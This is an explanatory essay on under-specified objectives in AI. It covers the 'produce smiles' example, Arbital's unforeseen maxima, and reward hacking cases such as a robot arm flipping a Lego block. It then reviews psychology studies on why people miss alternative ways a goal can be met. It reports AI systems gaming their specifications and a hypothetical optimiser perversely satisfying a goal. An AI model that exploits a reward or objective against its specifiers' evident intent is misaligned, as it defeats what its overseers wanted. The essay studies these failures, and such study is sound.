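# Under-specified objectives: why people miss other ways a goal can be met

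## What is an under-specified objective?

An under-specified objective is a goal whose wording allows outcomes that the person who stated it would reject. The usual example in writing about artificial intelligence (AI) is "produce smiles". People who propose this goal have happy people in mind, since happy people smile. But Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative*, an entry in a wiki about the design of advanced AI, lists other ways to get smiles. One is to give people regular doses of heroin. Another, for a machine with enough power over matter, is to convert everything within its reach into microscopic smiling faces. Both would produce more smiles than ordinary happiness, and the goal as stated allows both.

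The difficulty can arise wherever one party states a goal and another carries it out, so it is familiar to economists and lawyers as well as AI researchers. The *specifier* is the person or team who states the goal. The *specification* is whatever the specifier provides to convey it: words, a formula that awards points, a set of tests, or a collection of examples. A *realisation* is one concrete way of meeting the goal. For example, telling jokes and giving people heroin are both realisations of "produce smiles". Giving people heroin is also an *alternative realisation*, meaning one that the specification allows but the specifier did not have in mind.

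### Wanted, allowed and reachable

It helps to distinguish the outcomes the specifier wants, the outcomes the specification allows, and the outcomes that whoever pursues the goal can bring about.

| Outcome | Does the specifier want it? | Does "produce smiles" allow it? | Is it within reach today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good jokes that make people laugh | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quiet contentment, with no smiling | Yes | No | Yes |
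| Regular doses of heroin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Matter turned into molecular smiling faces | No | Yes | No |

This objective is under-specified because heroin and the molecular faces would also satisfy it. (Quiet contentment shows the opposite fault, a goal too narrow to count something good.) How much harm follows depends on what the machine pursuing the goal is able to do. In *Magical Categories* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a machine that pursues smiles. While it is weak, it can get them only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work correctly. The trouble starts when it becomes able to manufacture things at the molecular scale, even though its goal has not changed. A good record while a machine can do little is therefore weak evidence about what the same goal will lead to once it can do much more.

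The general worry is much older than this example. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared automatic machines to folk-tale magic that grants wishes too literally, such as the monkey's paw that grants a wish for £200 as compensation for a son's death at work. He also imagined a factory owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles nobody will buy. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky described an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its user wants to save an elderly mother from a burning building and asks for her distance from the building's centre to increase. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air. (In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky stressed that the essay is about how complex human values are,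 not whether a machine could understand them.) In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "perverse instantiation" to cases where an AI satisfies its final goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions, as Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us* explains. In Bostrom's version of the smiles example, the AI paralyses people's faces into a permanent grin. Bostrom held that forbidding direct interference with facial muscles would not solve the problem, according to the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Soon after the book, in about 2015 to 2017, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote for the Arbital wiki, according to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, and one of the wiki's entries put the idea into notation.

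That entry, Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, uses two letters. U is the objective as specified, here the number of smiles. V is what the specifier values, which includes people's happiness and a great deal else. An *optimiser* is any process that searches for whatever scores highest on U, and a *policy*, written π, is a rule by which an agent chooses its actions. E[U | π] then stands for the score on U that one should expect if the agent follows π. The mistake has three steps:

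1. The specifier looks over the policies that come to mind and finds that one of them, π₁ ("make people happy"), scores best on U. It is also good by the standard of V, so U looks like a fine goal to hand over.
2. The optimiser searches a larger set of policies. That set contains π₁, but it also contains π₀ ("make molecular faces"), which the specifier never considered.
3. It turns out that E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁], while E[V | π₀] is far below E[V | π₁].

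π₀ is an *unforeseen maximum*: a realisation that scores higher on U than the one the specifier expected, and that the specifier did not think of. The specifier's comparison was correct as far as it went, since π₁ really is the best of the policies considered. And an objective can be under-specified without having an unforeseen maximum. If π₀ were out of reach, or scored below π₁, a process that maximises U would still settle on π₁ and nobody would notice the gap.

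Arbital's main illustration is a proposal that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He suggested that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing the data from its senses, and expected this to lead it to science and art, since both find patterns in experience. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that a machine could score higher by building a device that encrypts long, regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The data look random and will not compress until the key arrives, when they compress to almost nothing. Nobody built either machine, so the case shows only that a listener found a higher-scoring option that the speaker had not mentioned. It illustrates the definition, but it isn't evidence of how often people make this mistake when they specify objectives.

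### How a machine receives a goal

Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, where nobody writes out the system's behaviour by hand. In *reinforcement learning*, the most relevant branch, the specifier supplies a *reward function*, a program that scores what the system has just done. In a game, it might give one point for each coin the system collects. Specifiers can write the function themselves or train a second system to predict how a person would rate the behaviour.

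The policy is usually a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns what the system observes into its next action. *Training* means repeatedly letting the system act, computing the reward, and adjusting those numbers so that higher-reward behaviour becomes more likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes this as a search through the space of possible policies, so training is itself an optimiser in the sense above. *Deployment* is the use of the finished system on real tasks. Some of those tasks will be unlike anything in training, and researchers call such situations *out of distribution*.

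The specifier conveys a goal through both the reward and the situations in which the system earns it. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for policymakers, distinguishes three levels of specification that help show where each can fail. In its example, a robot has to carry a mug across a room. The *ideal* specification is everything the designer wants, including that the mug and the other objects in the room stay intact. The *design* specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a penalty for slowness and another for coming too close to things. The *revealed* specification is what the robot does once it is in use. The ideal corresponds to V and the design to U. The design can differ from the ideal, and the robot's behavior can differ from the design.

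### Leaving something out, or getting it wrong

A specification can fail by omitting something that matters or by misstating what the specifier wants. Suppose a robot gets a reward for each box it moves across a room, and the reward has no term for a vase that later turns up in the way. That objective is under-specified in the strict sense. Rudner and Toner also describe a tool that Amazon developed for rating job applications. It learned from the résumés of people the company had already hired, so it treated similarity to past hires as a measure of quality, and it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". This objective is better described as *mis-specified*, because similarity to past hires is not what makes a candidate strong.

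Many faulty objectives can be called either false or incomplete. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, recount an experiment in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. The reward can be called false because nobody wanted a high bottom face for its own sake. It can also be called incomplete because the height condition was reasonable but didn't also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, or the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues use both descriptions, writing of "misspecification" in one place and of a specification that is "too broad" in another.

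Ambiguity is nearly unavoidable in a reward function because it assigns a number to every situation and action, whereas a sentence can leave a question open. If the function has no term for vases, it assigns the same number whether or not a vase survives, which wrongly implies that the person who specified it doesn't care.

Published usage therefore varies. Bengio and colleagues write that goal misspecification is often due to under-specification. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead calls a flawed reward "incorrect" and reserves "underspecified" for cases where several goals fit the training data equally well but differ on new data. Under the broad definition, an objective is under-specified whenever it can be met in a way the specifier would reject. This covers the vase, the Lego block and the several-goals case.

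### Why people rarely notice the gaps

Instructions between people are full of such gaps, which usually cause no harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use contract law to explain why. In an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, both sides assume, without writing it down, that the buyer won't have to pay for rotten peas and the seller won't have to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop. A contract that covers every contingency, which economists call a complete contingent contract, is routinely impossible to write. Some gaps are oversights, and others are deliberate because drafting takes effort, no court could verify the facts, or the parties expect to renegotiate when they know more.

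Courts and custom fill gaps in contracts with implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a person paid per box to carry boxes, who walks around a vase that is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the person knows that breaking one is wrong and expects it to lead to docked pay, a lost job, a bad reputation or guilt. A robot given the equivalent reward has neither that knowledge nor that expectation.

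The vase is safe here because the carrier can work out what the employer would want and also has reasons to act on it. When people lack such reasons, they readily exploit gaps even if they understand what was meant. Bengio and colleagues give the example of companies that employ large teams of lawyers to avoid tax within the letter of the law. Bostrom makes a similar point about machines, according to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his book. A very intelligent AI would know what its programmers had meant by "make us smile", but its goal would still be the smiles. The carrier's background knowledge is also hard to write down as a rule. "Do not break vases" is wrong if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and may be right again if the vase is sacred to those same patients.

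### Two places for the omission

In machine learning, the gap leads to two kinds of failure. One is *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on U in a way the specifier did not intend. It is usually called *reward hacking* when U is a reward. The omission here is in the objective itself. For example, the Lego reward had no condition about which way up the block should be.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, after that goal earned full reward in training. The reward may be entirely correct, but the training situations include none where the intended and unintended goals lead to different behaviour. For example, if the coin in a game is always at the end of the level during training, an agent may learn to head for the end of the level rather than for the coin.

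The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same division under slightly different names, calling an imperfect statement of the goal "goal misspecification". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the second problem, in which two goals may produce identical behaviour throughout training but different behaviour out of distribution. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. On that view, the two failures are related, because a missing training situation is an omission from the specification, just as a missing term in the reward is.

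The smiles example contains both. It came from an argument over a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted to build machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might count molecular smiling faces as smiles. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard called this plainly wrong, arguing that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley-face from a human one.

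A machine can learn to tell human smiles from molecular faces if someone thinks to show it both. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* describes a training set of pictures in which smiles are labelled positive, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car are labelled negative. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits all the labels, but so does a rule that also accepts molecular faces. The labels can't be used to choose between the two rules because none of the pictures shows a molecular face. Being able to distinguish two images does not determine how a new one should be classified. Hibbard's remedy works for any alternative that somebody has already named, so the dispute is about alternatives that nobody has named.

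The problem so far is a gap in the training examples. Yudkowsky then supposes that the gap is closed and the machine has learned exactly the concept of a human smile that Hibbard would endorse. A powerful enough machine could still tear off a human face, wire it into a permanent smile and manufacture copies. This would satisfy U, which the machine has learned perfectly, because U leaves out happiness.

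## Why do alternative realisations of a goal not come to mind?

Someone can add molecular smiling faces to a training set once somebody has thought of them, so a lot depends on why people don't think of them. The Arbital entry with the smiles example offers five explanations:

- People search only among options they would like.
- People skip options that break everyday generalisations.
- People notice that an option helps U and take it for the best way to get U.
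- People argue for the realisation that suits them.
- People hear criticism of U as an attack on something good.

The entry offers these explanations as speculation. It sets out to "psychologize" about an oversight, "assuming that was actually happening", and lists few documented cases. One is Schmidhuber's proposal about compression. In another, two people separately proposed using pictures of smiling faces to teach an AI which outcomes are good, though one has since changed their mind. The other cases come from informal discussions that the entry doesn't identify. But some of the explanations are claims about ordinary thinking, and psychologists have studied how people come up with options.

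### Searching only among options one would like

The idea of using dynamite never occurs to someone trying to open a stuck jar, so they don't have to reject it. Arbital uses W for what a person intuitively wants, which is related to V but not identical to it. Arbital suggests that the brain only generates options that rank high on W, since there is little point in generating options it would reject at once. Molecular smiling faces rank very low on W, so a person who asks what would produce smiles doesn't think of them and never compares them with jokes.

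Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, tested a closely related question. Participants read short stories about people with a problem and judged whether various actions were possible. In one story, Josh's car breaks down on the way to the airport. The actions were hailing a taxi (ordinary), fixing the car by banging on it (improbable), teleporting (physically impossible), sneaking onto public transport (immoral) and selling the car in exchange for a ride (irrational). Across all the stories there were 144 actions. Half the participants had 1.5 seconds to judge each one, and the other half had unlimited time.

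Time pressure made no real difference to how participants judged the ordinary actions. But participants in a hurry called the immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40% of the time, whereas those who reflected rarely did so (Phillips, 2017, *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*). In a blog post about the same research, Phillips (2017) adds that the effect was smaller for irrational actions than for immoral ones. The results were similar when the question was what a person "could", "might" or "may" do. Phillips and Cushman conclude that people's default sense of what is possible often leaves out bad options, and that people correct it if they stop to think.

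This fits the idea of a filter on W, but the filter is only partial, since even in a hurry people accepted the bad actions as possible more often than not. The experimenters also named every action, so participants only had to judge it, whereas a specifier has to think of it unaided. People who quickly dismiss an action when it is presented to them probably don't readily think of it themselves, but the experiment doesn't show how often they fail to.

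Time pressure might also have made people answer at random or say "no" more often. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, a later study from Phillips's laboratory, addresses both explanations. In one of its 12 stories, Emily bakes a cake for her son's class and realises just before serving it that it contains nuts, to which one child is allergic. She could serve ice cream instead, or lie that the cake is nut-free. The researchers had 192 people judge whether 240 such actions were possible, and time pressure again made them more likely to call immoral and irrational actions impossible.

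A general bias towards "no" can't explain the results, because people in a hurry were *more* willing to call physically impossible actions possible. Random answering is harder to rule out, since it would pull every judgement towards the middle, making immoral actions seem less possible and teleporting more possible, as the researchers found. But it should also have lowered the ratings of ordinary actions in the 2017 experiment, and they barely changed. Stronger evidence against it comes from another 584 people, who each answered one of five moral questions about the same 240 actions, such as whether an action was acceptable or whether someone should do it. Random answers would weaken the correlations between those questions, but for immoral actions the average correlation was 0.226 among slow answers and 0.829 among fast ones. Random answering therefore can't fully explain the results, and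 haste seems to push people towards a shared default.

Another team, Watkins and Brandt (2019), replicated the original finding in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study's plan before they collected the data. They also found that the effect depended on how immoral the action was, for instance killing a person or torturing a child. They expected a wartime setting to change people's answers, because killing combatants is permissible in war, but it did not do so in the way they had predicted. This is a small sign that the default doesn't easily adjust to the rules that apply in a situation, which matters for anyone trying to think through the options of a machine with unfamiliar goals.

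### What comes to mind first

Judging an option is different from thinking of one. Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, came closer to the second by asking for the first number that came to mind. They drew up 40 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. One group of 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal amount. A separate group of 100 gave the first number they thought of, preferably within five seconds. Each person saw 20 of the 40 quantities. These are some of the mean answers:

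| Quantity | Judged average | Judged ideal | First to come to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television in a day | 3.38 | 1.63 | 2.87 |
| Sugary drinks in a week | 9.17 | 2.41 | 5.91 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on a high-school exam | 33.00 | 2.17 | 19.50 |
| Miles walked in a week | 9.79 | 12.96 | 9.96 |
| Percentage of middle-school pupils who suffer bullying | 17.59 | 0.81 | 19.46 |
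| Drinks a "frat bro" has in a weekend | 11.12 | 6.63 | 15.64 |

For 26 of the 40 quantities, the first number that came to mind fell between what people judged to be average and what they judged to be ideal. About a third would have done so by chance. In a regression predicting the first number from both judgements, the coefficient was 0.77 for the average and 0.18 for the ideal. So what people thought was good affected what came to mind, but much less than what they thought was usual.

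The last two rows of the table don't fit. The number of drinks for a "frat bro" (a stereotypical member of an American college fraternity) was well above the judged average, even though people thought the ideal was lower. Perhaps people recognise the stereotype by its heavy drinking, and this raised the number rather than goodness.

The second experiment used an invented hobby, "flubbing", so that the researchers could control both how common and how good each amount was. They showed 400 participants how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in the past week, with a health grade for each amount. Half the participants learned that flubbing was healthy, and half learned that more than a few minutes was dangerous. Then, without warning, the researchers asked for the first number of minutes that came to mind. Their answers averaged 60.47 minutes when flubbing was healthy and 33.78 when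 it was dangerous. Their estimates of the average they had seen differed much less, at 49.48 and 40.77.

To check whether any extra information would have had this effect, Bear and colleagues ran a follow-up with 101 people, some of whom learned about the altitude at which people flubbed instead of flubbing's effect on health. Health information moved the first number further than altitude did (34.59 minutes against 41.16), though the evidence for a difference was not overwhelming (p = 0.038).

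The flubbing data also let the researchers ask how commonness and goodness combine. If they simply add up, an option can come to mind by being very common or by being very good. If they multiply, a low value on either is enough to keep it out. The multiplying version fitted better, even though the adding version had two more adjustable numbers. It has the form

chance that x comes to mind ∝ Stat(x) × Ideal(x) + C

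where Stat(x) is how common the amount x was, Ideal(x) is how good it was on a scale that stops at 1, and C is a small constant that gives every amount some chance. When flubbing was healthy, Ideal(x) was e^(0.084(x − 80)) + 0.047 for amounts below 80 minutes, and 1 above that. C was 0.0005.

Suppose the amounts people flubbed follow a bell curve centred on 45 minutes, with a standard deviation of 15. Sixty minutes is about 60% as common as 45. But Ideal(60) is about 0.23 and Ideal(45) about 0.10, so under the formula, 60 minutes is roughly a third more likely to come to mind.

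An option that is both rare and bad, such as molecular smiling faces, gets almost no weight because the formula multiplies two small numbers. The formula also suggests that rarity is the stronger barrier. The 0.047 means that the worst amount of flubbing keeps about a twentieth of the weight of the best, whereas a sufficiently rare amount keeps only the constant C. This comparison is tentative, because unhealthy flubbing is only mildly bad and an amount of time spent on a hobby is not a way of achieving a goal.

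Goodness influences what comes to mind from an early age. Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz (2025), in *The development of the "first thing that comes to mind"*, told children aged four and five whether longer or shorter objects were better, then asked them to show on a slider the first one that came to mind. Their answers averaged 68 when longer was better and 23 when shorter was better (*Supplementary tables*).

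Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. They suggest that this default mainly helps people make decisions. People could do endless things at any moment, and most of the improbable or harmful ones aren't worth considering. Cushman similarly told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that ordinary people "want to be practical about the world" rather than perfectly accurate about it.

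In *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value*, Adam Morris, Phillips and others report nine experiments with 3,972 US residents. They argue that people come up with options using *cached* value, a quick estimate stored from past experience, instead of working out how useful each option would be now. Tacos might be a poor choice tonight because you had them yesterday, but they still come to mind if you generally like them. In *What comes to mind?*, Mills and Phillips (2022) describe a result in which people asked to think of a food they would least like for dinner still thought of foods they generally like.

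Mills and Phillips doubt that value is the fundamental factor, though. People asked to name a crime are more likely to think of murder than jaywalking, although jaywalking is less bad. They propose that people search by whichever features matter most for the category. For crimes, seriousness matters more than value. In decisions, the features that matter most often indicate value, which would explain the earlier results.

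To test this, they asked 123 people to list ten members of familiar categories, such as zoo animals and vegetables, and analysed seven of the categories. Other participants suggested features that set the members apart and rated each member on them. Another 300 people had 30 seconds to list as many members with a given feature as they could, which measured how naturally people think in terms of that feature. The more naturally people thought in terms of a feature, the better it tended to predict which members had come to mind. The correlation was 0.607 overall and ranged from 0.278 for jobs to 0.911 for chain restaurants.

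Mills and Phillips don't think people avoid bad options just because they are bad, which matters for the Arbital explanation. Someone asked for ways to make people smile may think of jokes because jokes are central to that category, and someone asked for ways an AI could be dangerous may readily think of something terrible. Both could still miss molecular smiling faces, which aren't central to either category.

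### Chess players and other minds

Arbital raises its own objection to the filter. Chess players routinely look for the moves an opponent would most like to make, which they couldn't do if people could only search among options they like. The explanation therefore seems to rule out too much.

According to the entry, thinking about someone else's options may require deliberately setting aside one's own preferences and adopting theirs. Chess players do this because they know the opponent wants to win, but someone who has warm feelings towards an imagined AI may not. A second explanation in the entry is that people may be bad at adopting some goals even when they try. It is easy to imagine an opponent who wants you to lose, or an AI that wants to kill you because it hates you. But nobody in our evolutionary past wanted to turn everything into tiny smiling faces, so we may have no ready way of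 thinking like something that does.

Phillips and Cushman have suggested a similar division. In *The impossibility of immorality* (Medical Xpress, 2017), Phillips describes one way of evaluating possibilities that people use for their own actions and "the actions of those close to you", and another that lets them contemplate bad behaviour in others. Without the second, people would never anticipate a threat. If that is right, whether people fear or trust an AI could affect which of its options come to mind. It would also explain how someone alert to hostile machines can still miss what a friendly-sounding goal allows.

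The experiments only partly support this. Josh and Emily were strangers in a story, and participants still ruled out many of the immoral things Josh and Emily could have done. So thinking about another person is not enough to remove the filter. The dinner experiment suggests that even a direct request for bad options doesn't remove it completely.

Arbital doesn't mention that chess also makes the task easier by defining every legal move, so a player can work through the moves without inventing any. Someone who asks what could produce smiles has no such list. A player's ability to find a painful reply on the board is therefore weak evidence that the same person would think of an unlisted way to meet a goal.

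None of these studies asked people to predict what an optimiser would do. Participants judged what Josh could do, gave a number for a hobby, or listed vegetables. A more direct test of the filter would give everyone the goal of producing as many smiles as possible, then ask half of them how they would pursue it and the other half what a machine with no other goal would do. Similar answers from both groups would suggest that people don't take the machine's perspective. If the second group suggested methods such as giving people heroin or paralysing their faces, the filter would look like a much smaller problem.

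### Skipping options that break everyday generalisations

Schmidhuber's proposal is hard to explain by the claim that people only search among options they like, because the encryption device that Yudkowsky described in reply is strange but not obviously wicked. Arbital's second suggestion is that people don't search among strange options unless they make an effort to.

An option is "strange" in the sense used here if it violates a generalisation that usually holds in human experience. For the molecular faces, the generalisation is something like "most problems are not solved with tiny molecular things", which is broader than "nobody wants smiles smaller than an inch". People rely on rules like this without ever having stated them, so they don't notice when they have used one to exclude an option. The highest-scoring way to meet a goal may well break such a rule. For example, if nothing in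 the goal limits how small a smile can be, the way to get the most smiles is to make each one tiny.

Much of the evidence above fits this explanation at least as well as the first. In the study of everyday quantities, the amount people considered average predicted the first number much better than the amount they considered ideal. In the flubbing experiment, rarity alone was enough to keep an amount from coming to mind. Mills and Phillips also note that, in earlier research on concepts, the category members that came to mind first tended to be the ones people judged most typical.

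*Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* reports that people who had to answer quickly were more likely to judge improbable actions *impermissible*. One such action was Emily discovering that there happens to be a nut-free cake in the house, which wrongs nobody. The shift was clearer for improbable actions than for irrational or physically impossible ones. The researchers interpret this to mean that when people are in a hurry and an action doesn't register as a real possibility, they don't see it as permissible either.

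Strangeness and badness are hard to separate in most of the examples that worry AI researchers. Heroin is bad but familiar, while the encryption device is strange but harmless, although one could call it pointless, and people in a hurry also tend to rule out irrational actions. Molecular smiling faces are both strange and bad. The finding that commonness and goodness multiply suggests that these faces would be especially hard to think of, but no experiment described here used options nearly so far outside ordinary experience. The strangest actions in Phillips's studies were things like teleporting, which are physically impossible, whereas a sufficiently capable machine may be able to make the molecular faces.

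Skipping strange options is usually sensible. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* points out that generating options is different from listing everything one could do, such as standing on one's head, buying seven cans of tomatoes, or buying eight. Anyone who had to go through such a list before each decision would never get anything done. When one person gives another a goal, both tend to skip the same options, which is another reason gaps in everyday instructions usually do no harm. An optimiser that searches without these habits may settle on an option that neither person would have considered.

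### Stopping at an option that helps

A person can also miss an alternative without having any trouble imagining it, by never looking for one. They see that making people happy would produce smiles and conclude that a machine that maximises smiles will make people happy. Arbital describes this as confusing the helpful with the optimal. In the notation from earlier, what the person has established is

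E[U | π₁] > E[U | do nothing]

but the conclusion requires

E[U | π₁] ≥ E[U | π] for every available policy π.

Checking the first claim takes one comparison, but checking the second means comparing against every other policy the machine could follow, including those nobody has thought of. A person who doesn't notice this difference has no reason to search further, because they think they have already answered the question.

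The entry suggests that people may make a related mistake by imagining the machine as an agent that "sorta wants to produce some U as a hobby" and stops once it has produced a reasonable amount. An optimiser, unlike such a hobbyist, would not be content to tell jokes.

Arbital's evidence for this explanation is an impression of how people behave in discussions. Those who miss an alternative seem not to have searched for one, rather than to have searched and found nothing. These two failures call for different responses. Someone who didn't search may only need to be asked whether anything would score higher, but someone who searched and found nothing needs help from elsewhere. Exercises that widen the search might help either of them.

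People can miss many useful actions even when they try to think of them. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* describes an experiment by Gettys and colleagues in which individual undergraduates came up with only about half of the useful ways to deal with a realistic problem. It also cites an argument by Dougherty and colleagues that limited working memory reduces the number of hypotheses people consider and makes them focus more on the one they already have in mind.

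So even a specifier who looks for other ways to meet a goal should expect to miss many of them. But the students in the experiment knew that their task was to produce many options. The confusion between helpful and optimal concerns people who don't realise that they have such a task, and the experiment didn't measure how common they are. The actions the students missed were also *useful* ones, which people have every reason to look for. Harmful actions are presumably harder to think of, given the results on default possibilities, but Gettys and colleagues' finding doesn't establish that.

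### Resisting an alternative that someone else has named

If people missed alternatives only because they didn't search for them, they should change their minds quickly when someone points out a higher-scoring one. According to Arbital, they resist more than this explanation would predict. The entry calls this an empirical observation but gives no data, and it concedes that people push back in any argument, sometimes very strongly.

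One explanation it offers is that people slip into a habit of persuasion. An employee who wants a raise does better to tell the boss that it will make the project more efficient than to say "I like money". More generally, it helps to be able to argue that what you want is also the best way to serve someone else's goal. A person who hopes that an AI will make people happy may treat the AI a little like that boss, arguing that making people happy is the best way for it to get smiles. Molecular smiling faces are then a rival proposal, so the person looks for reasons why they would be bad at producing smiles and doesn't want to look for other rivals.

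Some evidence suggests that people's wishes affect which possibilities they accept. *Thinking about possibilities* (Redshaw and Ganea, 2022) describes studies by Epstude and colleagues of how Americans judge alternative versions of past events, such as what would have happened if Trump or Biden had not passed a disputed tax cut. Strongly partisan Democrats and Republicans were more likely than non-partisans to find an alternative plausible when it suited their politics. These studies differ greatly from the situation Arbital describes, because the participants weren't trying to persuade anyone to act, and political loyalty is probably stronger than attachment to a proposal about AI.

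Resistance can also be reasonable. Hibbard, for instance, gave an argument for rejecting the molecular faces, and one can think it fails without supposing that he was protecting a favourite proposal. Others might attribute such an exchange to poor communication rather than a failure to see the alternative. The entry notes the danger of explaining away one's opponents and advises readers who aren't yet convinced that the oversight is dangerous to read the argument for that first. It also links to an essay that suggests people check whether they instinctively dislike *any* alternative suggested for achieving the stated goal. Someone who does is probably not assessing the alternatives on their merits.

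Arbital's last explanation is that people can confuse praising something with endorsing it as an AI's only goal. Some people propose giving an AI a single goal and choose something very good, such as democracy, freedom or, in the entry's joking example, apple pie. Disagreeing can then sound like a lack of enthusiasm for apple pie. But a person can think apple pie is wonderful without believing that an agent that maximises only apple pie would be beneficial. Someone who says that a universe containing nothing but apple pie would have little value isn't saying that apple pie is bad or should be left out of the AI's goals.

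The entry cites no experiment on this and is tentative about whether the problem is real. If it is, the entry suggests that it probably depends on some of the other problems, especially the filter on what people would like. Someone who thinks freedom is the only goal an AI needs may imagine the AI promoting it only in ways that also keep people safe, fed and on good terms with their neighbours, because no other ways come to mind. Freedom then looks sufficient, because they have used their other values to rule out every version in which it isn't, without noticing.

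## Is the failure one of foresight or of communication?

All five of Arbital's explanations describe the problem as a failure to think of something. The cognitive scientists Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers think the mistake happens earlier. In their view, people who give a machine a faulty objective usually haven't noticed that it differs from the goal they have in mind, so they see no reason to wonder what else it might allow.

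They made this argument in a commentary on *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), an article about "proxy failure", in which someone rewards a measurable stand-in for a goal and the stand-in diverges from the goal. The article opens in Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials who feared plague paid for dead rats. When the corpses piled up, the officials paid one cent per tail instead. Soon live rats without tails were running around the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the bounty.

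John and colleagues give three reasons why stand-ins are imperfect. The goal is often hard to observe; nobody can count rats continuously, for example. Choosing consistently between options also requires ranking them on a single scale. And nobody can predict everything people will do in response to a reward. Ullman and Bridgers doubt that this last reason, the foresight account, describes what usually goes wrong when people give goals to machines.

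### The goal behind the words

Ullman and Bridgers rely on a model of communication in which a speaker's goal is hidden from the listener and the speaker's words are evidence about it. The listener combines what they heard with what they already believe about the speaker:

P(goal | words) ∝ P(words | goal) × P(goal)

A resident of Hanoi who hears the request "bring me rat tails" can infer that the officials want fewer rats, even though the words don't mention that goal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the request the resident thinks the officials are 200 times as likely to want fewer rats as to want a collection of tails. Officials who wanted tails would certainly ask for them, while officials who wanted fewer rats might ask for tails only one time in ten, and otherwise ask for corpses or offer traps. After the request, the odds that the officials want fewer rats are 200 × 0.1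 to 1 × 1, or 20 to 1.

People infer what a speaker means so easily that they rarely notice doing it. Ullman and Bridgers think an engineer does the same when reading a loss function, a formula that scores a machine's errors. An engineer who knows that the project is about stacking checks "reward the height of the red block's bottom face" and reads it as "stack the red block on the blue one". Most machines don't make that inference and find whatever scores best on the formula.

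If this is right, it explains why a specifier might never begin the search that, according to Arbital, people do badly. LaCroix goes further and argues that AI systems can't be robustly aligned with human values without linguistic communication (*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, 2022).

The Hanoi case doesn't fit the communication account very well, though. The breeders presumably knew that the officials wanted fewer rats, but they bred rats anyway because the bounty paid for tails. The officials failed to foresee how people would respond to the money. Ullman and Bridgers use the case to argue more narrowly that "bring me rat tails" is no different in kind from "kill all the rats". A listener has to infer the goal from either sentence, and could deliberately misunderstand either. For example, someone could obey the second by breeding rats and then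 killing them.

In their reply, John and colleagues praise the commentary but are unsure that it describes proxy failure. They want a proxy to be a number so that researchers can apply the mathematics of optimisation to it. They also stress that a proxy can fail without anyone trying to game it, if a process keeps selecting whatever scores highest. A reward function fits both descriptions, because it is a number that training pushes upwards and its author reads it as a statement of what they want.

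### Ruling something out without thinking of it

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein described a similar case in a note beside section 70 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone says, "Show the children a game." The listener teaches the children to gamble with dice, and the speaker objects that they didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have been thinking of ruling out dice when giving the order, and he clearly expects the answer to be no.

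A speaker can rule something out without having thought of it. Nobody who asks for a children's game has considered every unsuitable one, yet the request usually works because the listener fills the gap, just as a worker walks around a vase without being told to. This is a problem for the view that the failure is one of foresight, because it suggests that who is listening matters more than how much the speaker can imagine. But if the listener can't fill the gap, the speaker still needs foresight or some substitute for it.

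The speaker's objection is fair because they would have said no to dice if anyone had asked. If the listener had instead taught the children poker with matchsticks for stakes, the speaker might not have known whether they minded. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed unclear cases like this in a 1958 essay and in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car.

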